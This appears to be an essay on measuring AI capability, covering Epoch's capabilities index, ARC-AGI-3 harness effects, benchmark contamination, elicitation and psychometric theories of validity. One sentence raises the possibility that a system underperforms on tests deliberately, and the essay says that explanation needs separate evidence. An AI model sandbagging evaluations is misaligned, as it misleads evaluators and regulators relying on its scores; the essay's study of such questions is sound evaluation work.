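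The gap also depends on giving credit for partial success. None of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task in November, so if Epoch had counted only acceptable work, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would both have scored 0%, and the equation would have passed. The Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, counts only acceptable work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the share of projects on which human judges found an AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The share was 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, up from 2.5% for the best system at the benchmark's launch. The gap between the two Claude models is only 7.5 percentage points, but in log-odds it is about four-fifths as large as the gap between 65% and 82%.

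### Is "real work" a second dimension?

Even if Hong's result isn't chance, adding a second capability for real work wouldn't explain both that result and the ranking on GDPx, another test of professional work. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx with 14 companies that supply specialised data. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2 had more of a single "real work" capability, it would have come out ahead on both tests.

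Claude Opus 5.5's results are a similar reason for caution. Its ECI was 169 in October, 5 points below Fable 5.2's later score. Yet Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Opus 5.5 is still ahead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two tests in which a judge assesses finished work. But Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, where judges also assess finished work.

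One departure from the equation does recur, in software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra did badly at it on GDPx despite its first place, and Lee had already scored its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, 3 points below Fable 5.1 in software engineering but 2 points above it on the general index. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and scores near 50%, the general index would predict that GPT-6 Astra leads by 5 percentage points, while the software scores imply that it trails by 7 or 8.

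Epoch's software figures may be unreliable on their own, because a model can get a score for one field with informative results on as few as two benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. But SemiAnalysis found the same weakness using its own tasks and a later version of the model. That finding is better evidence for a second dimension than the 17 points.

Open-weight models may be another exception. Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers push harder for high benchmark scores, so the index may understate how far they trail. In the October round, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

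The equation has had successes too. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169 on the general index and at 171 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, which includes many benchmarks that the general one leaves out. The two models could easily have scored differently on the second index, although Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests. They also report that GPT-6.1 Sol, with an ECI of 168, won 20% of its runs of the video game Slay the Spire at the hardest setting, while GPT-6 Astra won 17%. OpenAI made both models, however, so their similar results may partly reflect similar training.

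### What the gap means for the equation

The equation is probably false if it is taken literally as a claim about every task. The software results are evidence against it even if Hong's 17 points turn out to be luck.

The equation does much better as an approximation. In Lee's breakdown, the scores for mathematics and software differ from the general scores by 2 to 4 points. The best models gain about 14 points a year, so errors of this size hardly matter when we compare models released two years apart. But two leading models released in the same month may be only a point or two apart, so the ECI gives little guidance about which one will do better on a particular kind of work.

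The results on Epoch's own work tasks bear on the ECI even if the ECI only ever meant capability at benchmarks. Epoch lists these tasks among its benchmarks, and rightly, since they are a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To exclude them, Epoch would need a reason that doesn't depend on how the models did.

Hong and colleagues report that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Epoch could therefore limit the equation, in advance, to clearly defined tasks. Results could still contradict this narrower claim. The Astra models' weakness in software engineering would already be a problem for it, because much of that work is clearly defined.

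## What evaluators do when a result does not fit

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers calculated with Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge kept the laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. Le Verrier worked out where the planet had to be and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory. Galle looked on the night of September 23, 1846, and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

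In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same thing with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and it was shifting 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). He proposed another planet, closer to the Sun. A country doctor reported seeing it, and astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy, by then measured at 43 arcseconds, without an extra planet.

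Le Verrier's proposal of Vulcan was as reasonable as his proposal of Neptune, because both times he saved Newton's laws by adding something that a telescope could find. Vulcan would have become an excuse only if its supporters had answered every failed search by making the planet smaller or darker. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the law of gravity instead. If gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 rather than 2, Mercury would move as observed. But the Moon's orbit would then turn by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, and by 1903 Ernest Brown had calculated the Moon's motion accurately enough to rule that out.

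The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) why astronomers have such choices. To predict where Uranus will be, they need Newton's laws and also a list of the bodies that pull on it, their masses and some optics. These further premises are *auxiliary assumptions*. If L is the law, A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliary assumptions and P is the prediction, then

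L ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → P.

If P turns out to be false, at least one statement on the left is false, but logic doesn't tell us which.

The same goes for the earlier prediction that Claude Fable 5.2 would score 84% on a benchmark where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20% and GPT-5 scored 50%. Suppose it scores 60% instead. An evaluator can give up the equation, or keep it and blame the benchmark, the number of dimensions, the way someone ran the test, or a mix-up about which system took it. Any of these may be right. To find out which, the evaluator needs evidence other than the misfit itself, the equivalent of a telescope observation.

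### Blaming the benchmark

Sonnet and GPT-5 might have seen some of the answers in training. Their scores would then be too high, and so would the prediction for Fable 5.2.

Evaluators can check whether a model has memorised a benchmark by writing new questions of the same kind. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), using about 1,200 problems modelled on an old benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading ones scored about the same. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions also tended to have larger drops, which is evidence of memorisation that doesn't depend on the scores alone.

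Keeping the questions secret helps too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the ARC-AGI puzzles, explains that the organisers report top scores only on task sets they hold back. A lower score on the secret tasks doesn't by itself prove contamination, though, because the public ones may be easier. An evaluator who suspects contamination only when a rival's model does well can defend almost any ranking.

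The answer key may also be wrong, which is common enough to take seriously. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Aryo Gema and colleagues, 2024) rechecked 5,700 questions from a widely used benchmark of general knowledge and estimated that about 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contained errors.

An evaluator who rechecks only the answers marked wrong can bias the score upward. Suppose Fable 5.2 is marked right on 60 of 100 questions, and someone reviews only the other 40. The reviewer may find correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the key, but will miss any wrong answers among the 60 marked right, so the score can't fall. In a fair review, the reviewers check all the questions, or a random sample, without knowing how any model answered.

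### Adding a dimension

If the benchmark is sound, Fable 5.2 may be weak in the skill it tests. The evaluator can then give each model two capability scores instead of one, for example one for mathematics and one for software.

With d capabilities per model, and a slope for each of them on every benchmark, the number of surplus constraints in a full table of N models and K benchmarks is

(N − d − 1)(K − d).

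For ten models and ten benchmarks, this gives 72 constraints with one capability, 56 with two and 42 with three. With nine capabilities it gives none, so the equation can fit any table. An evaluator who adds a dimension for each result that does not fit is only naming those results. A new dimension is a discovery if it predicts results that were not used to find it. The weakness of OpenAI's Astra models in software engineering did this when it appeared again on another company's tasks.

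Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, show that adding one skill to an analysis can change the score for another. They gave small language models several tasks, including choosing a film similar to four others and spotting sarcasm. In one analysis, poor film choices could only be attributed to weak social reasoning. When they added "world knowledge", the social reasoning scores rose markedly, even though the answers were the same, because the errors could now be attributed to not knowing the films. The second explanation may well be better. The answers alone don't establish that, but quizzing the models about the films would help.

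### Blaming the way the test was run

Fable 5.2 might have scored 84% with better prompts, better tools or more reasoning time. Evaluators call the work of getting a system's best performance *elicitation*. Poor elicitation often does explain a low score, but it is also the easiest explanation to abuse.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of ARC-AGI, is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. Players must discover the rules and the goal by making moves. The score compares the number of moves a system needs with the number people need, and a system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, although it had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics.

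OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. After every move, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning, so it had to work out the game again. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as ARC-AGI in Epoch's equation, this gain would correspond to nearly 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about half a year of progress.

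OpenAI had evidence for its explanation besides the low score. A model that keeps losing its reasoning should waste effort repeating it, and with the new settings Sol produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI also already used those settings in its products. The weak point is that the company looked for a fault because the score was low, and it would have had less reason to inspect the harness after a surprisingly high one. But the explanation has since held up for a model that OpenAI didn't make. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard harness and 97.5% on one that kept its reasoning between moves.

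It is less clear how much help still counts as elicitation. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got 95.35% on the public games from the same GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing the model. Their software has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They also reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result, so luck may explain a little of the gain, but it can't explain most of it.

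Either the software brought out a capability that Sol already had, or it supplied a method that Sol lacked. Running a much weaker model with the same software could help show which. If that model also scored 95%, the software would account for most of the result.

Without stated limits, "Fable 5.2 can score 84%" means that some way of running it produces 84%. One success would prove this, but no number of failures could refute it, because there is always another prompt to try. People who test for dangerous abilities have good reason to worry about untried prompts, since a user may later find one that works. They can still make the claim refutable by limiting it in advance to a stated set of tools, number of attempts and budget.

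### If it tried

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes lucky guesses. The condition about trying explains why elicitation matters, since a chatbot that refuses to write an insulting poem may still be able to write one, just as a sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano. Harding and Sharadin put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't want to assume that a language model has intentions, and much of their paper is about making the word precise.

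This seems right as an account of what people mean by capability. But it gives an evaluator another number to adjust. Suppose a model tries on a share t of the tasks, solves a share p of those it tries, and never succeeds without trying. Its score is then

t × p.

A score of 60% could come from a model that always tries and solves 60% of the tasks, or from one that tries on 71% of them and solves 84% of those, so the score need not contradict the equation's prediction. But if we can choose a new t for every score, trying is no more useful a concept than Feynman's gorce, because we can fit any table of results by assuming that every model could solve every task and attributing each lost point to a lack of trying.

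So evaluators need separate evidence of whether the model tried. Sometimes this is easy to get, because they can see in the transcript that the model refused or answered a different question from the one they asked.

In other cases the evaluator needs an experiment. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish the features of a situation that make a task harder from those that give a system an incentive to attempt it. They reserve "capability" for how success varies with difficulty, and call the tendencies that vary with incentives "propensities". An evaluator could give a model the same sums twice, once as an idle question and once as part of a tax return. If the model does better on the tax return, its score on the idle question understated what it can do. The evaluator can conclude this without assuming anything about the model's capability.

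The amount of computation a model uses may also be evidence. Jo and Wilson adapt an equation that psychologists use for people's response times:

log T = τ + φζ + βZ + ε.

T is the amount of computing a model spends on a question, measured for example by the length of its reasoning. τ is how much work the question requires, ζ is the model's general inclination to think at length, and φ is how much that inclination matters for the question. βZ covers outside influences such as hardware, and ε is random error. If a model that usually writes pages of reasoning stops after two lines on every question in a benchmark, the equation will show that something is unusual, whether or not the answers are right.

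But length is a poor measure of how hard the model tried. It may have stopped early because it found the questions easy, or wrongly thought they were. ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's scores at six effort settings. On the standard harness, the model scored 62.7% at "max", but it scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%).

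A system might also underperform deliberately, and that explanation too needs evidence other than the low score.

### One model with two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It also received a score of 70.3%, because ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The *standard* harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The *provider adapter* lets a model use the memory features its maker designed for it, so it keeps its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

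| | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The last figure for Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one score per model without naming the harness. The harness was presumably the adapter, since Gemini 4 Argon's score in *Results* matches its adapter result. If so, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on one harness and trails it by 2 on the other.

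GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with a notebook and 100% with OpenAI's memory system, so strictly neither score belongs to the model alone. ARC Prize says that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one shows how models compare when they all have the same equipment, and ARC Prize made the same point in its July reply to OpenAI, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. The adapter shows how well a model does with the equipment its maker built for it. A company choosing a product to buy will mostly care about the adapter score. Someone who wants to know how well a model can keep track of a game through its own notes will care more about the standard score.

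Scores are easy to misread when people leave out which harness was used. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. Setting this against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% compares two harnesses as well as two models. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still an impressive improvement.

In Epoch's equation, C_m is the capability of model m, so someone has to decide what counts as one model. It is reasonable to count GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its memory system as two models, provided that the same two models are used on other benchmarks. The version with the memory system should then also do better on other long tasks where it needs to remember what it has tried, and this could turn out to be false. But if the evaluator declares a new model whenever a score doesn't fit, each model ends up with a single score, and no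 result can contradict the equation.

### Stating the assumptions first

Jo and Wilson mainly propose that evaluators say what they mean by capability before they interpret a score. A score is evidence of capability only if evaluators already have a theory of how the two are connected, and most don't state it. Reporting the average share of right answers, for example, treats every question as equally informative.

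They work through one source of misfits in detail, the wording of questions. In the simplest theory a model's result on question i is

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ.

Here θᵢ is how well the AI model can do on the question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the wording xᵢ, and εᵢ is random error. For an item response model, they replace θᵢ with σ(θ − bᵢ), where θ is the AI model's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty.

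With the new term alone, we could blame any bad result on the wording. Jo and Wilson therefore assume that the effects of wording average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question, which makes this explanation testable. If someone rewrites every question in 20 ways and Fable 5.2 still averages 60%, the original wording wasn't the problem.

They ran this kind of test on seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using eight tasks. In one task, the model picks the word with more letters, "fit" or "rice", and in a reworded version it picks the longer of the two. For each question they drew 20 rewordings and, where relevant, also shuffled the answer options. The average score on the original wording differed from the average over the rewordings by as much as 15 percentage points. On a rhyming task, the original wording gave one Llama model a lower score than the rewordings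 did, but gave a Qwen and a Gemma model higher scores.

Some rankings changed too. In both the Qwen and Gemma families, a smaller model scored higher than a larger one on the original wording of questions about causation, but the larger model had the higher average score across the rewordings.

Jo and Wilson also report that results on a single question typically moved by 10 to 50 points between wordings. This figure is harder to interpret because they seem to have asked each rewording only once. The score of a model unaffected by the wording, but right at random half the time, would also move by 50 points. The 15-point shifts are better evidence because they are averages over at least 146 questions. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the shifts were about 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions. All these models are old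 now, so the numbers may not hold for current ones.

Nobody knows the full range of natural wordings, which weakens the assumption that wording effects average out. A person or a language model has to write the new versions, and may write them all in a similar style. Jo and Wilson accept this limitation and use rewording to test whether a conclusion is stable, rather than to find a true score.

To make such choices public, they propose an *Evaluation Card*. The evaluator uses it to state what a higher score should mean, whether the tasks call for different skills, which influences the test averages over or holds fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under other theories of capability. If the evaluator names the harness on the card for ARC-AGI-3 before anyone runs the test, a company that dislikes the result can still ask for a second test with another harness, but it can't quietly replace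 the first number with the second.

### Dropping the question or changing the equation

Specialists in educational testing have argued for half a century about results that do not fit. Suppose a school arithmetic test includes a question about cricket scores. Pupils who follow cricket get it right and others often don't, however good they are at arithmetic, so the results don't follow the Rasch model.

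An analyst in the tradition of Georg Rasch would look into the cricket question and probably remove it. These analysts calculate how far the answers to each question stray from the model's predictions, relative to what chance would produce. A ratio near 1 is fine, and many of them become suspicious at about 1.3. Analysts in the other tradition keep the question and change the equation. In 1968 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum published a version in which each question has its own slope, and the cricket question would get a low one.

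In 2004 David Andrich, an Australian specialist in the Rasch model, described the two camps as having incompatible paradigms. His side values the model because it allows comparisons between pupils that don't depend on which questions they answered. A question that doesn't fit the model spoils those comparisons, so his side thinks the analyst should find out what is wrong with it. Giving the question its own slope removes the misfit from the statistics, but the gap between two pupils then depends on the question.

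The other side replies that a statistical model should describe the answers people actually give. In the late 1970s the British statistician Harvey Goldstein objected to plans to use the Rasch model for monitoring standards in schools, partly because dropping questions for statistical reasons can change what a test covers. If word problems don't fit the model alongside plain sums, an analyst could remove them all, leaving a test that fits well but omits much of what schools teach.

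Both replies have merit, and the choice depends on whether the analyst has a reason to remove a question apart from its poor fit. Anyone who reads the cricket question can see that it requires knowledge of cricket, but there is no such reason to remove the word problems, since solving them is part of what the test was for. After removing questions, the analyst should also try the shortened test on new pupils. The worst-fitting questions in any set fit badly partly by chance, so removing them will improve the fit to the old answers even if the model is wrong.

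Epoch follows Birnbaum and gives each benchmark its own slope. It could probably have kept the Rasch model with a strict enough rule for discarding benchmarks. But such a rule might well have removed the software benchmarks, on which the Astra models do worse than their general scores predict. The index would then fit the remaining benchmarks better but be less useful to a company that wants a model to write software.

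## Letting the test define the capability on purpose

If Epoch can choose benchmarks for their usefulness to buyers, it could also stop looking for a capability behind the scores and define capability as whatever its procedure produces. A score of 174 would then not be an estimate of anything else. A physicist and a psychologist defended much the same position in the 1920s.

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every existing pressure gauge broke down, so he had to devise a series of new ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). AI evaluators have a similar problem when models outgrow a benchmark. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view now known as *operationalism*. On this view,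 length measured with a ruler and the distance to the Moon measured by timing light are two concepts. Strictly, they need two names, but Bridgman allowed one name if the methods agree wherever both can be used.

Four years earlier, the psychologist Edwin Boring had written in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test". He offered this as a narrow starting point, which psychologists would keep until observation allowed them to extend it. He thought they could still discover a good deal about intelligence in this sense, for example that it stops growing at about age 14 and that different tests rank people in nearly the same order.

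Boring also discussed army surgeons who were competent but had scored low. He accepted both facts and suggested that the surgeons had taken longer than others to acquire their skill. That suggestion goes beyond his definition, because someone could check it against the surgeons' training records. Epoch could similarly accept that its top-scoring models fall short of its employees, but any explanation it gave would need its own evidence.

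### An index instead of a hidden cause

Psychology teachers came to treat Boring's sentence as a joke, but van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom took it up again in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014). People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the usual explanation is a common cause, general intelligence. The three psychologists favour *mutualism*, the theory that abilities help each other to develop. For instance, a child with a good memory learns words quickly, and knowing more words makes stories easier to remember. Test scores would then be correlated even without a common cause.

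If mutualism is right, an intelligence score is an *index*, which summarises its parts as the Dow Jones average summarises share prices. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. Someone's status rises because they got a pay rise, not the other way round.

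Adding a benchmark to an index changes the quantity it defines. Suppose Model A scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in coding, while Model B scores 60% and 76%. A has the higher average, 70% to 68%. If a memory benchmark is added, on which A scores 40% and B scores 56%, B has the higher average, 64% to 60%. Both rankings are right if the averages are indexes, because each index defines a different quantity. Similarly, a price index that includes rents can rise faster than one that excludes them without either being wrong. But if the averages were estimates of one hidden capability, at least one of the rankings would be wrong.

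There is also no hidden true value behind an index. Borsboom and his co-authors argue that someone who takes this view should speak of "determining" a score, because there is nothing to estimate. This is slightly too strong, because a score can differ from what the same calculation would give with more data. A statistics office that collects prices from 500 shops can get the average for all shops wrong, and an evaluator who runs each task once can get the average over many runs wrong.

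That matters for the ECI, because Epoch's table is mostly empty. Someone who calls the ECI an index of all its benchmarks is therefore still assuming the equation is roughly right about the missing scores. We could avoid this assumption by defining the ECI as whatever the program prints, but then we would have no reason to expect the same ranking from a full table.

According to van der Maas and colleagues, the choice between indexes is practical and depends mainly on how well they predict things people care about. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested this with a public leaderboard of AI models that includes four benchmarks designed to resemble paid work. A single number seems to be enough for the 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks. The first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the variation, and the four work benchmarks don't form a factor of their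 own.

Zhu then hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Using three numbers per model instead of one reduced the squared error slightly, by 0.037 on a scale where always guessing the average would give about 1. With prediction methods based on decision trees, one number did better than three. No statistical criterion had picked out three factors, so a believer in hidden causes would struggle to say what the extra two numbers stand for. Someone who only wants a useful index can publish all three without saying what they stand for.

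### A score that is openly a definition

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, present their score as a definition from the start. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. To turn this into a number, they take ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities are related. Each ability is worth 10 points:

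| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The points for each ability are divided among narrower tasks. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-4 got 2 points for arithmetic, 1 each for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus, for a total of 4 out of 10.

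The weights are a choice. If we gave the first three abilities 20 points each and split the other 40 equally among the remaining seven, GPT-5 would rise to 74 and GPT-4 to 41 with the same answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights "one of many possible configurations". They also recommend publishing all ten results, because a system that scores 90% overall could still be unable to store any new memories.

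But the zeros for memory storage are empirical findings. Anyone could refute GPT-5's zero by telling it several things one day and getting it to recall them the next. The score also refers to kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. A company that trains its model on the published examples hasn't necessarily solved the task, since an evaluator can write new examples. So the definition is less strict than Bridgman's, and a grader who reports 57% can be mistaken.

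It is also an empirical question whether these ten abilities are related in AI systems as they are in people, and whether a higher total predicts anything outside the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, so a system that scored 100% but couldn't hold an office job would not refute them. But if it failed at an ordinary mental task missing from the list, they would have a reason to change the list. Boring regretted that psychologists had used the word "intelligence", because most people mean much more by it than a test result. Most people also mean much more than that by "AGI".

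### What a pure definition gives up

On Epoch's own work tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, while GDPx, the other test of professional work, ranked Astra first. Most people would say the results conflict about which model is better at such work, and would want to know why. A strict operationalist would say they don't conflict, because each test defines its own capability, and Fable 5.2 has more of one while Astra has more of the other. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that this approach would leave science with an endless number of concepts. Donald Gillies, another philosopher, pointed out that if a method defines its concept, there is no point in asking whether the method is valid.

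Epoch's index, the ECI, is supposed to compare models that took different benchmarks, which would be impossible if each set of benchmarks defined a separate capability. Borsboom and colleagues consider a test with three questions, a, b and c. If every test defines its own quantity, then a and b together measure one thing, and b and c together measure another, so we can't state the requirement that all three measure the same thing.

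Bridgman would have allowed a shared name for methods whose results agree. *Operationism again*, from a later debate among psychologists, replies that a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly may both read 37. Agreement is significant only if we have some idea what the two methods have in common.

Another objection is that a defined score can't explain why a system succeeds. If capability means doing well on Epoch's benchmarks, then saying that Fable 5.2 solved a problem because of its capability only means that it solves many such problems. This is true, but we lose little, because the useful explanations usually come from elsewhere. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the test software discarded its reasoning after every move, and nobody could have learned that from a capability score.

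The objection about untested tasks is more serious. Suppose a company wants to know whether Fable 5.2 can audit its accounts, and no benchmark in the index covers audits. The company has to assume that models with a higher ECI do better at audits, which is a rough empirical law. A strict operationalist could reply that the company should test the model on audits. That is good advice, but people want a general score mostly because they can't test everything.

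### Meaning from a network, or from a cause

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wanted to keep the tests without letting any one of them define a trait. They argued that a word like "anxiety" gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, the laws that connect anxiety with other traits and with things people can observe. This resembles Putnam's idea that a cluster of laws fixes the meaning of "force". It also avoids having a separate concept for every method of measurement, which worried Hempel. No one method can measure the temperature of both the Sun and a gas in the laboratory, but physicists speak of temperature in both cases because one theory connects them.

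Cronbach and Meehl argue that a test is a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, and a poor one if it improves only the scores. Suppose a company coaches a model by training it on thousands of benchmark-style problems, and the model's ECI rises by 5 points but its time horizon and performance at real work stay the same. By Boring's definition, the model has become more capable. On the network view, which is closer to what a customer would say, a 5-point gain should have come with a time horizon about twice as long, so the missing improvement counts against treating the new score as a measure of capability.

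Many benchmark developers don't look for evidence of this kind. Zhu cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks, of which only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measure what they are supposed to.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this approach suits language models better than it suits people. An evaluator can easily give the same model hundreds of tests, more than a psychologist can give a volunteer. But so far few laws connect AI capability with anything else, and people disagree about which ones belong in the network. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists, one of whom counts only open assaults as aggression while the other includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggression and the other that it doesn't. Epoch's work tasks could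 divide evaluators in the same way if some took capability to include good judgement and others limited it to clearly defined tasks.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set a stricter standard. A test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. This standard gives the right answer about memorised benchmarks. Suppose every company's training data contained some of the answers, and larger companies' data contained more. The scores might still correlate well with other benchmarks, because larger companies also tend to build better models, so the network would look sound. But the differences in scores would come partly from memorised answers, and to that extent the test would be invalid.

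It is harder to say what would have to exist for 174 to meet this standard. Freiesleben notes that researchers studying the inside of language models have found mechanisms for narrow abilities such as addition. They could disable the addition mechanism and see whether the model fails at addition but still does well at other tasks. Nobody has found a comparable mechanism for general capability.

A good fit to the equation wouldn't show that such a cause exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which people toss coins and each toss counts as the answer to a question. The results fit the Rasch model perfectly because everyone has an even chance on every question, which is what the model predicts when every person's ability equals every question's difficulty. A hundred AI models that guessed the answers to true-or-false questions would fit it just as well.

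Borsboom also co-wrote the 2014 defence of Boring, and the two positions are compatible. If general intelligence doesn't cause test scores, then by his standard an intelligence test doesn't measure it, and the 2014 paper expresses doubt that "measurement" is the right word for an index. By the same standard, the ECI is only an index until someone finds the cause of the scores. That is no reason to abandon the ECI, since thermometers were useful long before physicists could say what temperature was.

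### A safety threshold stated as a score

Suppose a government requires a security review for every AI model with an ECI of at least 160, because it fears that such models could help criminals attack the power grid. The government can decide who runs the tests, which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and what the developer must do if it reaches 160. None of these decisions can be false, just as a country can set its driving age at 17 without claiming that people become safe drivers at that age.

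The rule should also name a version of the index. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch changed the scale, so a threshold of 3 set on the early scale would include practically every model if applied to the current one. Even on a fixed scale, adding a new benchmark could move a model across the threshold.

The government could also define a "dangerous model" as one that scores 160 or more. A model that scored 165 would then be dangerous by definition, whatever the evidence, but people would learn nothing about the power grid from that label. If the government means that such models are more likely to make an attack succeed, it needs evidence for that claim.

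Freiesleben and Zezulka describe four steps for supporting a claim that goes beyond the test. Researchers state the inference they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against each condition, and limit the inference to what the evidence supports. Here the scores would have to predict success at new tasks, and success at those tasks would have to correlate with success at attacks. This correlation would also have to hold among models that score close to 160, because comparing very weak models with very strong ones would not justify drawing the line there.

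Suppose evaluators let 20 models attack a simulated grid, and eight of the ten scoring above the threshold of 160 break in, along with one of the ten scoring below it. The threshold would help predict which models can break in, but it would miss one. If that model's developer trained it mainly for hacking, its general score might be so low that moving the threshold to 150 wouldn't catch it. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that could wage cyberwarfare or create a pandemic separately from AGI, and say that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

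A score based on cybersecurity tests would probably work better, but it would need evidence too. Kearns argues that tests of a specific ability should correlate more strongly with each other than with unrelated tests. If the cybersecurity tests correlated no more strongly with each other than with a history quiz, the government's cybersecurity score would be a general score.

The evaluators would also need to show that the models below the threshold had not underperformed. Even a reliable cybersecurity score would not measure danger, which also depends on who can use the model and how well the grid is defended. If engineers repaired the grid's weaknesses, the model would be less dangerous but its score would stay the same.
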